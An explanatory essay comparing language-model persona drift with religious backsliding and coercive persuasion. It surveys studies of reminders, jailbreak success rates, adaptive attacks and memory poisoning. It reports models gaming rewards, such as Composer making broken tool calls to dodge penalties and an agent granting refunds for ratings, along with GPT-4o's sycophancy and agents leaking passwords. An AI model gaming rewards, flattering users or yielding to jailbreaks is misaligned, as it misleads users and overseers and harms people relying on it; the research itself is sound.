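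Some of the fall may have occurred because the judges saw only the latest four turns, and a student who has already explained that he lost his homework has less reason to mention it again. But the fall is so large that this can hardly explain all of it. As these models lost their assigned characters, they may have been moving back towards the Assistant, whereas Lu and colleagues' models moved away from it.

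### What reminders can do

The obvious remedy for a forgotten instruction is to repeat it. Leins and colleagues compared five ways of doing this in 1,200 simulated conversations. A program inserted a message before one of the student's replies and removed it afterwards. In some conversations it did this after turns 8, 16 and 24, and in others when the symptom score had moved about 4.3 points from its first value.

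| Inserted message | Timing | Average score, first to last | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 27.5 to 7.6 | None |
| Two-sentence reminder to stay in character | Fixed | 26.9 to 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder to stay in character | After drift | 26.6 to 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description of the character | Fixed | 26.3 to 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description of the character | After drift | 26.2 to 12.9 | 38% |
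| New instruction about the symptoms that had changed | After drift | 26.6 to 18.9 | 87% |

Waiting for drift before sending a reminder brought no overall advantage. It didn't reduce the number of reminders either, because the models drifted so often that the program usually stepped in more than three times. The content of the message mattered more. The last row shows much the best result, but that method had an unfair advantage. A monitoring model wrote each new instruction after seeing how the student's score on every item of the symptom scale had changed, and the same scale then measured the result. The instructions may have steadied the whole character or only the 18 symptoms on the scale. None of the five methods stopped the decline completely.

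Reminders had smaller effects on Dongre and colleagues' measure. Restating the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced average divergence by 6% to 12%. In the rewriting task, the level around which Llama 3.1 8B settled fell from 20.4 to 17.6, but the level for the larger Llama 3.1 70B rose slightly.

In the most successful attempt, Ding and colleagues inserted one short exchange of about 78 tokens before the test question, and nearly every model's answers returned almost to the top of the scale. But in that exchange they told the model that it was an AI assistant and had no aesthetic preferences, which nearly dictates the answer to a question about its favourite programming language. The exchange also included an example of a correctly formatted command. On other formatting tasks, it helped no more than a similar exchange that didn't mention the persona. A reminder can get a drifted model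 to give the standard answers again, but it is harder to tell from these tests whether it restores anything more general.

### Safeguards in long exchanges

Almost all of these studies used simulated users, and the companies that could study real ones have published little. An exception is OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published in August after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The press report *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* quotes OpenAI's admission that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

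"Degrade" is slightly misleading, because the weights stay the same and the model would presumably give the user the hotline again in a new conversation. OpenAI's statement matters because it concerns a product that hundreds of millions of people were using. In it, OpenAI doesn't say how often the problem occurred or which mechanism caused it.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that after OpenAI changed its policies and training, safe responses in long conversations rose by 50% in tests about suicide and self-harm and by 16% in tests about harm to others. These were internal tests that imitated difficult cases, and OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so readers cannot tell how many unsafe replies remain. The update trained ChatGPT to notice when earlier messages make a later, innocent-looking request dangerous, which requires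 a model to make more use of a long context. This problem is slightly different from drift, which often calls for a model that the conversation influences less.

Further training may also help models remember instructions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions when they worked alone for long periods, and that training one of them to remember better kept it aligned for longer.

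## Is persona drift a kind of backsliding?

Persona drift can look very much like backsliding while it is happening, but the next conversation begins with the usual assistant. Over an afternoon, a careful assistant may start talking like a mystic or flattering the user, much as a convert may go back to his old bar. A convert who has slipped back, however, is in much the same state the next morning.

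| | Backsliding | Persona drift |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Weak ties, old company, old learning or disappointment | Text in the context window, or instructions missing from it |
| Speed | Usually weeks to years | From a single message to a few dozen |
| Direction | Usually towards an earlier way of life | Towards the Assistant, the other speaker or some other character |
| After the situation ends | Often continues | Stops with the conversation, unless stored memory carries something over |
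| What reverses it | New ties, reminders, a return to the community | Reminders, a change of subject, a new conversation |
| Choice and judgement | Converts partly choose their company and can think the change over later | The model answers whoever writes, and normally has no record of other conversations |

### Losing the cues

The case most like backsliding involved Paul, a personal assistant agent that ran all day on Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026, its user sent it an ordinary greeting on the chat service Discord. The agent replied that Paul was somebody else and that it had no direct access to Discord. Fraile Navarro (2026) traced the cause in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*

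Paul's software sent it regular automatic messages, called heartbeats, to keep it checking for things to do. Fraile Navarro first suspected that these had gradually worn the character away, but none of 46 attempts reproduced the failure as long as the system prompt described Paul. The cause was a software fault that left out the description of Paul whenever a session resumed, although the description had been included at the start and the earlier conversation was still there.

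In further experiments, the agent stopped answering as Paul after one or more heartbeats in 37 of 40 sessions without the description, and in none of the 20 sessions with it. Putting the description back restored Paul in all ten sessions that tested this. The agent also went on answering as Paul without the description in all 20 sessions where a conversation with a human that drew on Paul's character came just before.

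Like the apostle in Berger and Luckmann's example, this Paul lasted longer in the company of someone who treated it as Paul. But the human conversation also contained much more about Paul than the heartbeats did, so either the content or the company could have made the difference. Fraile Navarro also tested only one model in one kind of software.

Reminders help people too, although the evidence comes from ordinary believers rather than backsliders. Deepak Malhotra found that religious people at auctions were more likely than others to respond to an appeal to keep bidding for charity, but only on days when they visited their place of worship. Another possible explanation is that people are more relaxed on those days. Duhaime (2015), in *Is the call to prayer a call to cooperate?*, largely avoided this problem by studying Muslim shopkeepers in Marrakesh, where the call sounds five times a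 day. There too, the reminder made people more generous.

In both people and models, the effect of a reminder may last little longer than the reminder itself. When Leins and colleagues reminded a model of the student it was playing, its symptom score hardly changed over the next four turns. Over four turns without a reminder, the score fell by about five points. This comparison somewhat overstates the reminders' effect, because the turns without one include the start of the conversation, but the score clearly began falling again once the reminder was gone.

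### What a drifting model moves towards

Without its description, the agent usually identified itself as Claude. This change was in the direction we would expect in backsliding, from a character it had acquired recently, from a prompt, to one it had acquired earlier, in training.

However, in this analogy the Assistant persona is the product of the model's conversion, so Paul's reversion shows the conversion holding. The model is like a convert who forgets his lines in a play and goes back to speaking as he normally does. Drift away from the Assistant, towards something the model learned in pretraining, would be closer to backsliding.

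There is some evidence for this kind of drift too. Lu and colleagues found nearly the same dimensions of character in a pretrained-only model, so a model that leaves the Assistant persona is moving along dimensions that existed before the persona did. Similarly, extinction leaves a rat's first learning in place. But a pretrained model has no single earlier character to return to, whereas the Italian couple who left the Latter-day Saints had a particular church to go back to. A low position on the Assistant Axis doesn't show which character the model has moved towards, or whether that character was ever its usual one.

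Drifting models also pick up things from whoever they are talking to. In Ko and Geiping's debates between different models, each model moved towards its partner's usual end point and also sideways, in directions unrelated to the partner. The sideways movement averaged 73% to 89% of the distance between the two models' usual end points. Some of it is probably ordinary variation between debates, since replies can differ in many ways. The study didn't test whether any of it led back towards pretraining, but these models were not simply returning to an earlier state.

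Drift also doesn't always change how a model describes itself. In the long coding sessions that Ding and colleagues studied, models answered questions about their identity almost as they normally would, even when they had begun to express personal preferences. Similarly, a convert might start drinking wine but still call himself a Muslim.

### How fast it happens

Converts usually backslide over months or years, but a single message can be enough to make a model drift. Paul's sessions failed as often after one heartbeat as after fifteen. But in other settings, drift becomes more common as a conversation goes on. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) examined 449 sessions with a voice assistant for the care of older adults, and classed about a tenth of the assistant's turns as some form of drift. In sessions about physical wellness, the share rose from 3% in the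 first tenth of the session to 38% about two-thirds of the way through. In sessions about social wellness it never exceeded 11%, so length alone can't explain the rise. The study's categories, such as "functional" and "boundary" drift, probably overlap only partly with persona drift.

The difference in speed matters less than it seems, because an old habit can also come back quickly when a convert returns to an old setting. Like drift, this requires no new learning. Drift is much less like slow backsliding, in which a convert makes other friends, suffers some disappointments and gradually comes to think differently.

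### What the latest message explains

Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message largely predicts a model's position on the Assistant Axis. This seems to count against any comparison with backsliding, because a model whose position depends mainly on the latest message isn't gradually losing its character. But they add that the message itself depends on the conversation so far.

Suppose that twelve turns into a conversation about a bereavement, a user writes, "You're the only one who understands." Few people open a conversation that way. The message partly reflects the previous eleven turns, so it would predict the reply well even if those turns strongly influenced the reply. Earlier turns can affect the reply both directly and by changing what the user writes next, and a correlation between the latest message and the reply can't separate these effects.

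Researchers can measure the direct effect by keeping the question the same and changing what comes before it. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a "belief shift" as the difference between a model's answers to one question with and without the accumulated text. Ding and colleagues ran the same kind of test with a question about programming languages. The answers changed, so the latest message can't fully explain them.

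The direct effect may still be fairly small. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, gave models sequences of similar requests and recorded which ones they refused. Models were nearly 60 percentage points more likely to refuse a request after refusing the previous one than after complying with it. But when the researchers held the request fixed and varied the turn before it, the gap was only 5 points on one set of requests and 17 on another. This suggests that most of the original gap arose because neighbouring requests were alike, and a model that refuses one request tends to refuse similar ones. The comparison is rough, since the second test used a single model and only requests that were sometimes refused and sometimes not. But the carryover also became much weaker when the researchers shuffled the requests so that neighbours had little in common, which fits the same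 explanation.

Another way to test the direct effect is to keep the user's messages and change only the model's replies. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations about tasks such as coding and mathematics, scores rose by only 0.027 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A single reply could matter much more than this average suggests. Of 237 conversations that had gone badly, 64% contained at least one reply whose replacement improved the result. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that models often did about as well with a reduced history in real conversations too, partly because users' follow-up messages contained enough instruction by themselves. These studies measured the quality of the work, but a model's character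 may depend more on what it has already written.

Li, Li and colleagues point out that their method excludes any effect that passes through the user's later messages. In a long personal conversation, this could be the largest effect. The user remembers what the model wrote, changes their mind and writes differently.

### An evening's conformity

If a convert laughs at his old friends' jokes about the church one evening and says his prayers as usual the next morning, we would normally say that he went along with his friends, not that he backslid. Persona drift is usually closer to this than to backsliding, because it ends when the conversation ends.

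Psychologists have measured how much of this sort of conformity is only for show. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people judged the lengths of lines after several actors gave the same wrong answer. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues, 2018) cites a version in which people followed the actors 43% of the time when answering aloud, but only 12.5% when answering privately. People under no pressure made mistakes 1% of the time. So most of the conformity disappeared in private, but some people seem to have believed the group.

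Some of that belief lasts after the group has gone, though perhaps not for long. Huang, Kendrick and Yu (2014), in *Conformity to the opinions of other people*, asked Chinese students to rate photographs of faces, then showed them what the students believed was their peers' average rating. The Association for Psychological Science's *Personal Judgments Are Swayed by Group Opinion, but Only for 3 Days* reports that students who rated the same faces again after one or three days had moved towards the group's ratings, but those who did so after a week or three months showed no sign of its influence.

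If strangers' opinions of a photograph can influence people for three days, even slight human conformity can outlast a model's drift. People also often go along with a group because it can reward or reject them, which Kelman called compliance, but a change in the text is enough to make a model drift without any such motive.

### A hundred evenings

Small changes could still matter if they added up. Suppose that a convert's commitment starts at 1.0 and that each evening with his old friends multiplies it by 0.99. After 100 evenings it is

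0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Nobody would have noticed the effect of any one evening, but he has lost almost two-thirds of his commitment.

Suppose a model has 100 separate conversations, each starting at 1.0 and ending at 0.99. The model has had as many exposures as the convert, and each had the same effect, but the 101st conversation starts at 1.0.

Stored memory would put the model somewhere in between. If it carries over a tenth of each shift, every conversation starts at 0.999 times the starting point of the one before. After 100 conversations the starting point is

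0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

At this rate, the model would take about 1,000 conversations to reach the convert's 0.37.

The example probably exaggerates how easily converts slip, because it assumes that they never recover between evenings. The surveys of American adults suggest that most changes of opinion are temporary. If half of whatever the convert had lost came back before the next evening, his commitment would never fall below about 0.98, however often he went out. If commitment behaved like opinions about faces, weekly evenings might have no lasting effect, while nightly ones could. Religious commitment is surely more complicated than that, but repeated evenings can wear a convert down only if they have some lasting effect, such as a renewed friendship, a habit or a doubt.

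The example also makes the model look too stable, because it assumes that the user, like the model, starts afresh in each conversation. A user who ends Monday's conversation convinced that the model is conscious may open Tuesday's by saying so. The model's first reply may then be some way from the Assistant persona, even if the application stored nothing from Monday.

### Choosing the company and judging the change

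A convert can interrupt his drift. On his fortieth evening with friends, he may realise that he has stopped praying, and either see less of them or decide that they were right all along. He had some choice about whether to go, and he can compare what he thinks now with what he remembers thinking. A model doesn't choose its users, and in its fortieth conversation it normally has no record of the other 39 for comparison. It can comment on how its replies have changed within one conversation, but the text that changed the replies will also influence the comments.

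Some changes are improvements. The Italian bishop who left the Latter-day Saints had read evidence he thought he couldn't ignore, and a model ought to answer differently when a user gives it good evidence. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* distinguishes deliberate persuasion from the influence of text that builds up while a model reads or does research. Either could lead to a better or worse answer. But the bishop could keep examining his reasons for years and discuss them with his family, while a model's reasons, good or bad, are normally gone by the next conversation.

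Other people may also find it hard to tell that a change has happened. When the user objected that they were talking on Discord right then, the original agent went back to chatting as Paul. In Fraile Navarro's experiments, the same objection restored normal conversation in 13 of 37 sessions. But when asked who was speaking, only one of 18 agents that seemed to have recovered answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that still had the description. A pastor has a similar difficulty with a man who has lost his faith but still comes to church every Sunday. The pastor could ask him, but the man might have reasons not to tell the truth.

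## How does adversarial prompting differ from drift and from backsliding?

Drift and backsliding can happen without anyone intending them. A bereaved user who draws a model away from the Assistant persona is usually looking for comfort, and a convert's old friends may only want a drink with him. In adversarial prompting, someone deliberately writes input to make a model act against its training. A successful attempt is called a jailbreak.

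Whether a prompt is adversarial depends on what its writer wants, which the text may not reveal. In the conversations that Lu and colleagues examined most closely, some users tried to elicit bad behaviour with a single jailbreak, some escalated slowly over a long exchange, and some conversations went wrong because of their subject, without anyone trying. Slow escalation is the hard case to classify, because a user who is gradually persuading herself that a model is conscious might send much the same messages as someone who has planned every step. If the text in the context window is the same, the model will respond to both users in the same way.

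Intent still matters because it affects what happens after a refusal. A sincere user will probably change the subject or give up, but an attacker will try another approach.

### How often attacks succeed

Lu and colleagues tested attacks that told a model to play a character likely to go along with harmful requests. They used 1,100 combinations of character and question, covering 44 kinds of harm. Their three models gave harmful replies 0.5% to 4.5% of the time when asked the questions alone, and 65.3% to 88.5% of the time when also told to play the characters.

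These attacks seem to work partly through the same internal change as drift. When the researchers pushed a model's activations towards the Assistant, it gave fewer harmful replies and usually answered the question harmlessly instead of refusing. Activation capping cut harmful replies to these attacks by nearly 60%, but more than a quarter of the attacks would still work.

The leading commercial models resist attacks much better than these three. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of automated attacks covering 7,826 harmful requests. Attacks that only disguised a request almost never worked. Most successes came from programs that used each refusal to adjust their next attempt, and the best of these succeeded against Opus 4.8 on about 11% of requests.

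Longer exchanges often help an attacker. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compared attacks in a single message with attacks over several turns on 15 commercial models. The success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4. But three Amazon models resisted attacks better over several turns than in one. Cisco's percentages aren't directly comparable with those of Lu and colleagues because the requests and attacks differed.

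How easily a model can be jailbroken varies greatly between companies. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models and counted "universal" jailbreaks, meaning those that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports 448 for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one on Grok cost about $58, while more than $14,000 of searching found none on the Claude and GPT models.

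Those two models aren't necessarily immune. FAR.AI built its attacks mainly from publicly known methods. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, its chief executive explains that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible, since it left out attacks that adapt to each refusal. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, used its own experts and found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The time its experts needed had risen from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, according to the government's release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

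### Prisoners in Korea and China

People also deliberately try to change each other's behaviour and beliefs, sometimes with much harsher methods than words. During the Korean War, Chinese officers tried to indoctrinate American prisoners, some of whom made propaganda broadcasts. Many Americans feared that the Chinese had found a way to control people's minds. The journalist Edward Hunter had already introduced the word "brainwashing" for this, translating it from a Chinese colloquialism.

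The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed returning prisoners for the US Army in 1953. *Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961) reports his conclusion that the indoctrination had changed few minds. The captors were much better at breaking up the prisoners' social ties, which got them a lot of collaboration from men whose politics stayed the same. According to the website Global Dashboard, they might get a prisoner to admit that America had faults, then to write and sign a list of them, then to discuss it in front of other prisoners. The site quotes Schein's finding that only a few men avoided collaborating altogether, and that most did things that seemed trivial to them at the time. This gradual escalation mostly produced what Kelman called compliance.

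Some Western civilians, including missionaries and students, went through more intense treatment after the Chinese government arrested them in the early 1950s. Many spent three to five years in prison. In a group cell, a prisoner's cellmates criticised him for hours and expected him to criticise himself. They treated even taking up too much room while asleep as a sign of a selfish character. When some of these prisoners reached Hong Kong, they told reporters that they had been spies and had deserved their sentences, although there was no evidence that they had spied.

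Schein and colleagues interviewed 15 American civilians, some of them several years after their release. Almost everyone who came out of China had confessed to something, but few had changed their beliefs. Some of those few began to have doubts within a few weeks to a year, once they could check what their captors had told them. Very few kept the new outlook for longer. Schein and colleagues expected that even for these people, much would depend on whether anyone at home supported their new values, as Berger and Luckmann would also have predicted.

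The researchers had looked for people who had clearly given way or clearly resisted, so their sample can't show how common each outcome was. *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (Lifton, 1961) comes closer to a count, though its sample wasn't random either. Lifton, a psychiatrist, interviewed 25 Westerners in Hong Kong after their release from Chinese prisons. He considered only one of them, a Jesuit priest, to be a truly successful convert, and he had heard of one or two more among scores of other prisoners. Three or four years later, most of the 25 spoke more harshly about communism than they had before their arrest.

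Lifton thought prison had deeper effects as well. His subjects still showed signs of fear and guilt, and he believed that nobody who had been through the process ever completely shed the worldview it taught. Many also told him the experience had made them more confident and more sensitive to other people. Unconscious influence of this kind is hard to verify, but the subjects' hostility is easy to understand, since they remembered what their captors had done to them.

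The confessions resemble jailbreaks more closely than the conversions do, because an attacker normally wants an answer from a model and doesn't need to change its values. A signed confession was useful propaganda whether or not the prisoner believed it. Likewise, instructions for making a weapon are dangerous even if the model would refuse to write them in its next conversation.

### Does "brainwashing" describe new religious movements?

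In the 1970s, when groups such as the Unification Church were recruiting students in the United States, some psychologists argued that these groups were using a version of the same process. Margaret Singer, the best known of these psychologists, places the Korean programme in a longer history of social and psychological manipulation in *The process of brainwashing*. That history includes the false confessions that communist governments extracted in Eastern Europe. Religious groups couldn't lock people up as a government could, but Langone argues in *Deception, Dependency, and Dread* that they had more in common with the thought reform Lifton had studied in Chinese universities, which did not depend on physically weakening people. On this view, the groups relied on subterfuge and rarely used force.

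Most sociologists of religion disagreed. *Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'*, an online collection of research on the subject, quotes their main objections. Schein himself had thought the Chinese programme rather a failure considering the effort that went into it, so it would be odd if religious groups had succeeded with much weaker methods. The groups were also small, and Barker found that most of their recruits soon left. By the mid-1980s, two scholarly associations had agreed to sign a court brief against the theory, but the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki later defended it.

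Lifton didn't fully agree with either side. He thought the word "brainwashing" was imprecise and doubted its usefulness. But in a 1989 preface he wrote that cults, which he defined as groups with a worshipped leader who exploits the members, use methods similar to thought reform. By then he had heard that people who tried to talk members out of cults were using one of his chapters, and that cult leaders were studying it too, ostensibly to keep their own groups from following the patterns it described.

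The numbers are strong evidence against the existence of a technique that recruits can't resist. They are weaker evidence about deception, because a group could mislead everyone it recruits and still lose most of them, perhaps because the recruits discover the deception. Finding out whether a particular group lied to its recruits requires looking at that group, and the word "brainwashing" doesn't help.

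### Trying again

One prisoner whom Schein and colleagues interviewed invented an organisation and confessed to working for it, because his captors had promised to release him if he confessed. When they kept him in prison, he realised they had lied and decided never to make another false confession. But the deception had also worn him down. He had begun to lose faith in himself for giving in, and over the following months he confessed and retracted three or four times.

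Neither effect lasts in a model with frozen weights. Unless the application has stored something, the model begins its next conversation neither more suspicious nor weaker than it was before the attack.

This is a great advantage to anyone willing to keep trying. If each attempt has the same probability p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

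P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of fooling the model, 3,000 attempts give the attacker about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Suppose a man is just as easy to fool the first time, but each failed attempt makes him half as likely to fall for the next. The attacker's total chance of success then stays below two in a thousand, however many attempts he makes. If the attempts wore the man down instead, as they partly did with the prisoner, the attacker's chances could be better than with the model.

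Real attacks on a model are not independent. A model that has refused a request 50 times will probably refuse it the 51st time, and FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks produced no universal jailbreak on the two strongest models. But the attacker can learn from each refusal even though the model can't, so later attempts may be better than the first. This is probably why adaptive attacks did so much better than fixed ones in the study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

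A successful attack can also be reused. A company runs many copies of a model at once with the same weights, so input that works on one copy will probably work on the others, though not every time, because models choose their words partly at random. An attacker can practise on one copy without making the others more resistant. A swindler who has fooled one man has to start again with his neighbour, who may be harder to fool and may already have heard about the swindle.

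The attacker can also choose which model to attack. According to FAR.AI's release, someone blocked by one company's safeguards can take the same request to another company.

The developer, however, can learn from an attack. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing models before and after release, Davies describes finding attacks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, reporting them, and working with the companies to fix them. Such a fix can protect every copy the company runs, including those nobody has attacked, whereas people have to warn one another, and not everyone listens.

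Such a repair can be quick. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government barred non-citizens from using it because of a jailbreak involving cybersecurity. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Anthropic then suspended the model for everyone because it could not tell which users were citizens. After Anthropic dealt with the jailbreak, the government lifted its restrictions, and the model was back in use on July 1.

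Anthropic can also make a repair without changing the model itself, by adjusting its classifiers, which are separate programs that check for dangerous requests. It made them more cautious for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so that a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. As a result, they also blocked some harmless requests, much as a person who has been swindled may become suspicious of honest strangers. In the system card for the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that it had reduced these mistakes and had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

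Repairs are less effective for openly available models like the three that Lu and colleagues tested. Anyone who has downloaded the old weights can keep using and attacking them after the developer releases a safer version.

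## What happens when a deployed system does keep learning?

When a model's weights are frozen, an attack or prolonged flattery in one conversation doesn't affect the next. Some products, however, do carry experience from one conversation to another. In the simplest ones, only a text file of notes changes. In others, the company retrains the weights every few months, or even several times a day. A user can usually delete a note, but only the company can undo a change to the weights.

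### Notes that accumulate

Coding agents often work from an instruction file. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a typical setup in which every new agent gets a short file called Claude.md, which points to longer documents that the agent can search. Claude and ChatGPT also save short memories about their users, so a system may begin its hundredth task with text that it didn't have for its first.

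A collection of notes may cause harm even if each note is harmless. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. An assistant at a medical practice stores accurate notes about one patient's diabetes treatment and her family's heart trouble. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication, and the assistant includes the first patient's details in its reply, even though nobody has attacked it.

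Counting such mistakes over time isn't enough to show whether they become more common as memory grows. The researchers ran an email assistant on 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its violations, such as leaking private information or making unauthorised promises, mounted up, but so did those of an assistant with no memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive. The researchers therefore copied the memory after every 200 interactions and tested the assistant on the same 40 questions with each copy. They attributed a violation to memory only if the assistant committed it with memory but not without, and if they could trace the bad content to something stored.

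They compared eight ways of organising memory in two invented offices, a medical practice and a university registrar's. Designs that searched widely through old material eventually produced violations on about 30% to 50% of the questions, while a design that favoured recent text mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. Summaries caused some of these violations. In one case, two emails promised severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 to two employees, and the assistant's summary turned these into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant said £20,000, which nobody had promised her.

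These rates are a poor guide to ordinary offices, because the stress test used questions that at least one design had already failed in a pilot. The rates showed the same rise on randomly chosen questions but were lower. The measure also does not count mistakes that memory prevented.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues then tested agents that work directly on a user's computer and keep their memory in plain text files. In each of 20 programming tasks, the agent had an earlier note of its own describing a procedure that could expose passwords. The researchers left that note unchanged and added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless notes. Passwords leaked more often as the memory grew in all seven combinations of model and software, and no agent ever pointed out the danger. GPT-5.4 leaked passwords in two of the 20 tasks on one platform and six on the other.

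The dangerous note was the same throughout, so the extra text must have made the agents more likely to follow it. This is much the same in-context drift that occurs in long coding sessions, but starting a new session doesn't remove it, because the software reloads the notes.

### What an agent learns from success

An agent can also keep notes on what worked. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B went through a set of software problems three times and summarised the strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs. It refused 99.4% of these requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share that the researchers counted as successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, the agent neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining quarter of requests.

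A single experience can change an agent's conduct. In another experiment, a customer service agent dealt with 100 simulated customers, and researchers gave it ten test questions after every ten customers. Its answers stayed about as safe as at the start until the sixtieth customer, when they suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began treating refunds as a way to get high ratings. This was one run with few test questions, but the change clearly lasted and had an identifiable cause.

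The researchers also wrote 40 case histories in which a shortcut had earned good ratings. In one, a medical assistant had earned them by reassuring people, and it advised a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. Seven leading models gave unsafe answers in 71.8% of cases on average, and in none when they had no memory. Because the researchers wrote the histories to favour the shortcut, the figure shows that models can draw a bad lesson from experience, but it doesn't measure how often they would in practice.

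Shao and colleagues suspected the agents were relying on past experience without thinking. They added an instruction to treat memories as references and decide independently, which cut unsafe answers to 51.4% and raised the coding agent's refusals to 66.9%. Deleting the memories should remove their effect completely, because the weights are still the ones the company released.

The way a system's parts work together can also change. In one experiment, a program spent 20 rounds improving the procedure that a model followed on coding tasks. The program settled on having the model write three answers and then choose one. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although neither the weights nor any stored memory had changed. This was apparently because the model tended to choose the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could also be the most dangerous.

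Attackers can also target a system's memory, because a false note may affect every later conversation. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with planted memories, misleading tool results and biased feedback. The agents became substantially less safe, and fixed warnings in the prompt were not enough to prevent this.

### The GPT-4o update

When a company retrains a model on users' feedback, the model's weights change. OpenAI did this repeatedly with GPT-4o, which it offered in ChatGPT under the same name from May 2024. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update released on April 24 and 25, 2025 made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive plans.

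For reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users, into one reward. The April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changing how much users' opinions count toward the reward can change which reply wins. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, and a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the reward and users' opinions for 20%, the candid reply wins by 0.66 to 0.50. If each counts for half, the flattering reply wins by 0.65 to 0.60, and training will make flattery more common even though neither reply's scores have changed.

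The new version did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, and the company released it. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

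The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data may not have been the main cause of the flattery. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and how recent its data was. It also said that stored memories made the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that they did so in general.

Unlike persona drift, this change was there at the start of every new conversation, including for people who had never pressed either button. It was also easy to reverse, because OpenAI still had the old weights.

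### Retraining every five hours

At Cursor, Jackson and colleagues cut the time between updates to about five hours. Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from people's sessions with the current version of Composer, the company's coding model. Software turns the users' responses into rewards, which a training program uses to update all the weights. The team then tests the new version, including on the company's own CursorBench, and releases it if it is not significantly worse than the last one. Because the cycle is short, the feedback is about the version in training or one very close to it. Feedback on an older version would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

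When the team compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, the model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often after this training. Users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and the team does not say how many people took part or whether the figures are relative changes or percentage points.

The model also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. To read a file or run a command, Composer has to call a tool in the correct format. The team originally threw out any example with an invalid call, so Composer could avoid a penalty by making a broken call on a task it was likely to fail. It began doing this, until the team started counting broken calls as failures. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The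 share of replies containing edits would have dropped sharply if the team had not noticed and changed the reward. The model needn't have planned any of this, since training makes behavior that avoids a penalty more common.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, because users trying to get work done will object. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is better by definition. The GPT-4o update exposes a weakness in this argument, since users in the trial liked the sycophantic version. A coding product is safer in this respect, because flattery doesn't make a program run. But a model could satisfy programmers perfectly while becoming more willing to help with a cyberattack, and checking whether its edits stay in the code wouldn't detect that change.

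### Catastrophic forgetting

A company can't simply keep training a model on whatever new data comes in. A neural network uses many of the same weights for everything it has learned, so training it on something new can overwrite something old. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when the loss is sudden. They first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer describes it as just as inevitable in today's language models.

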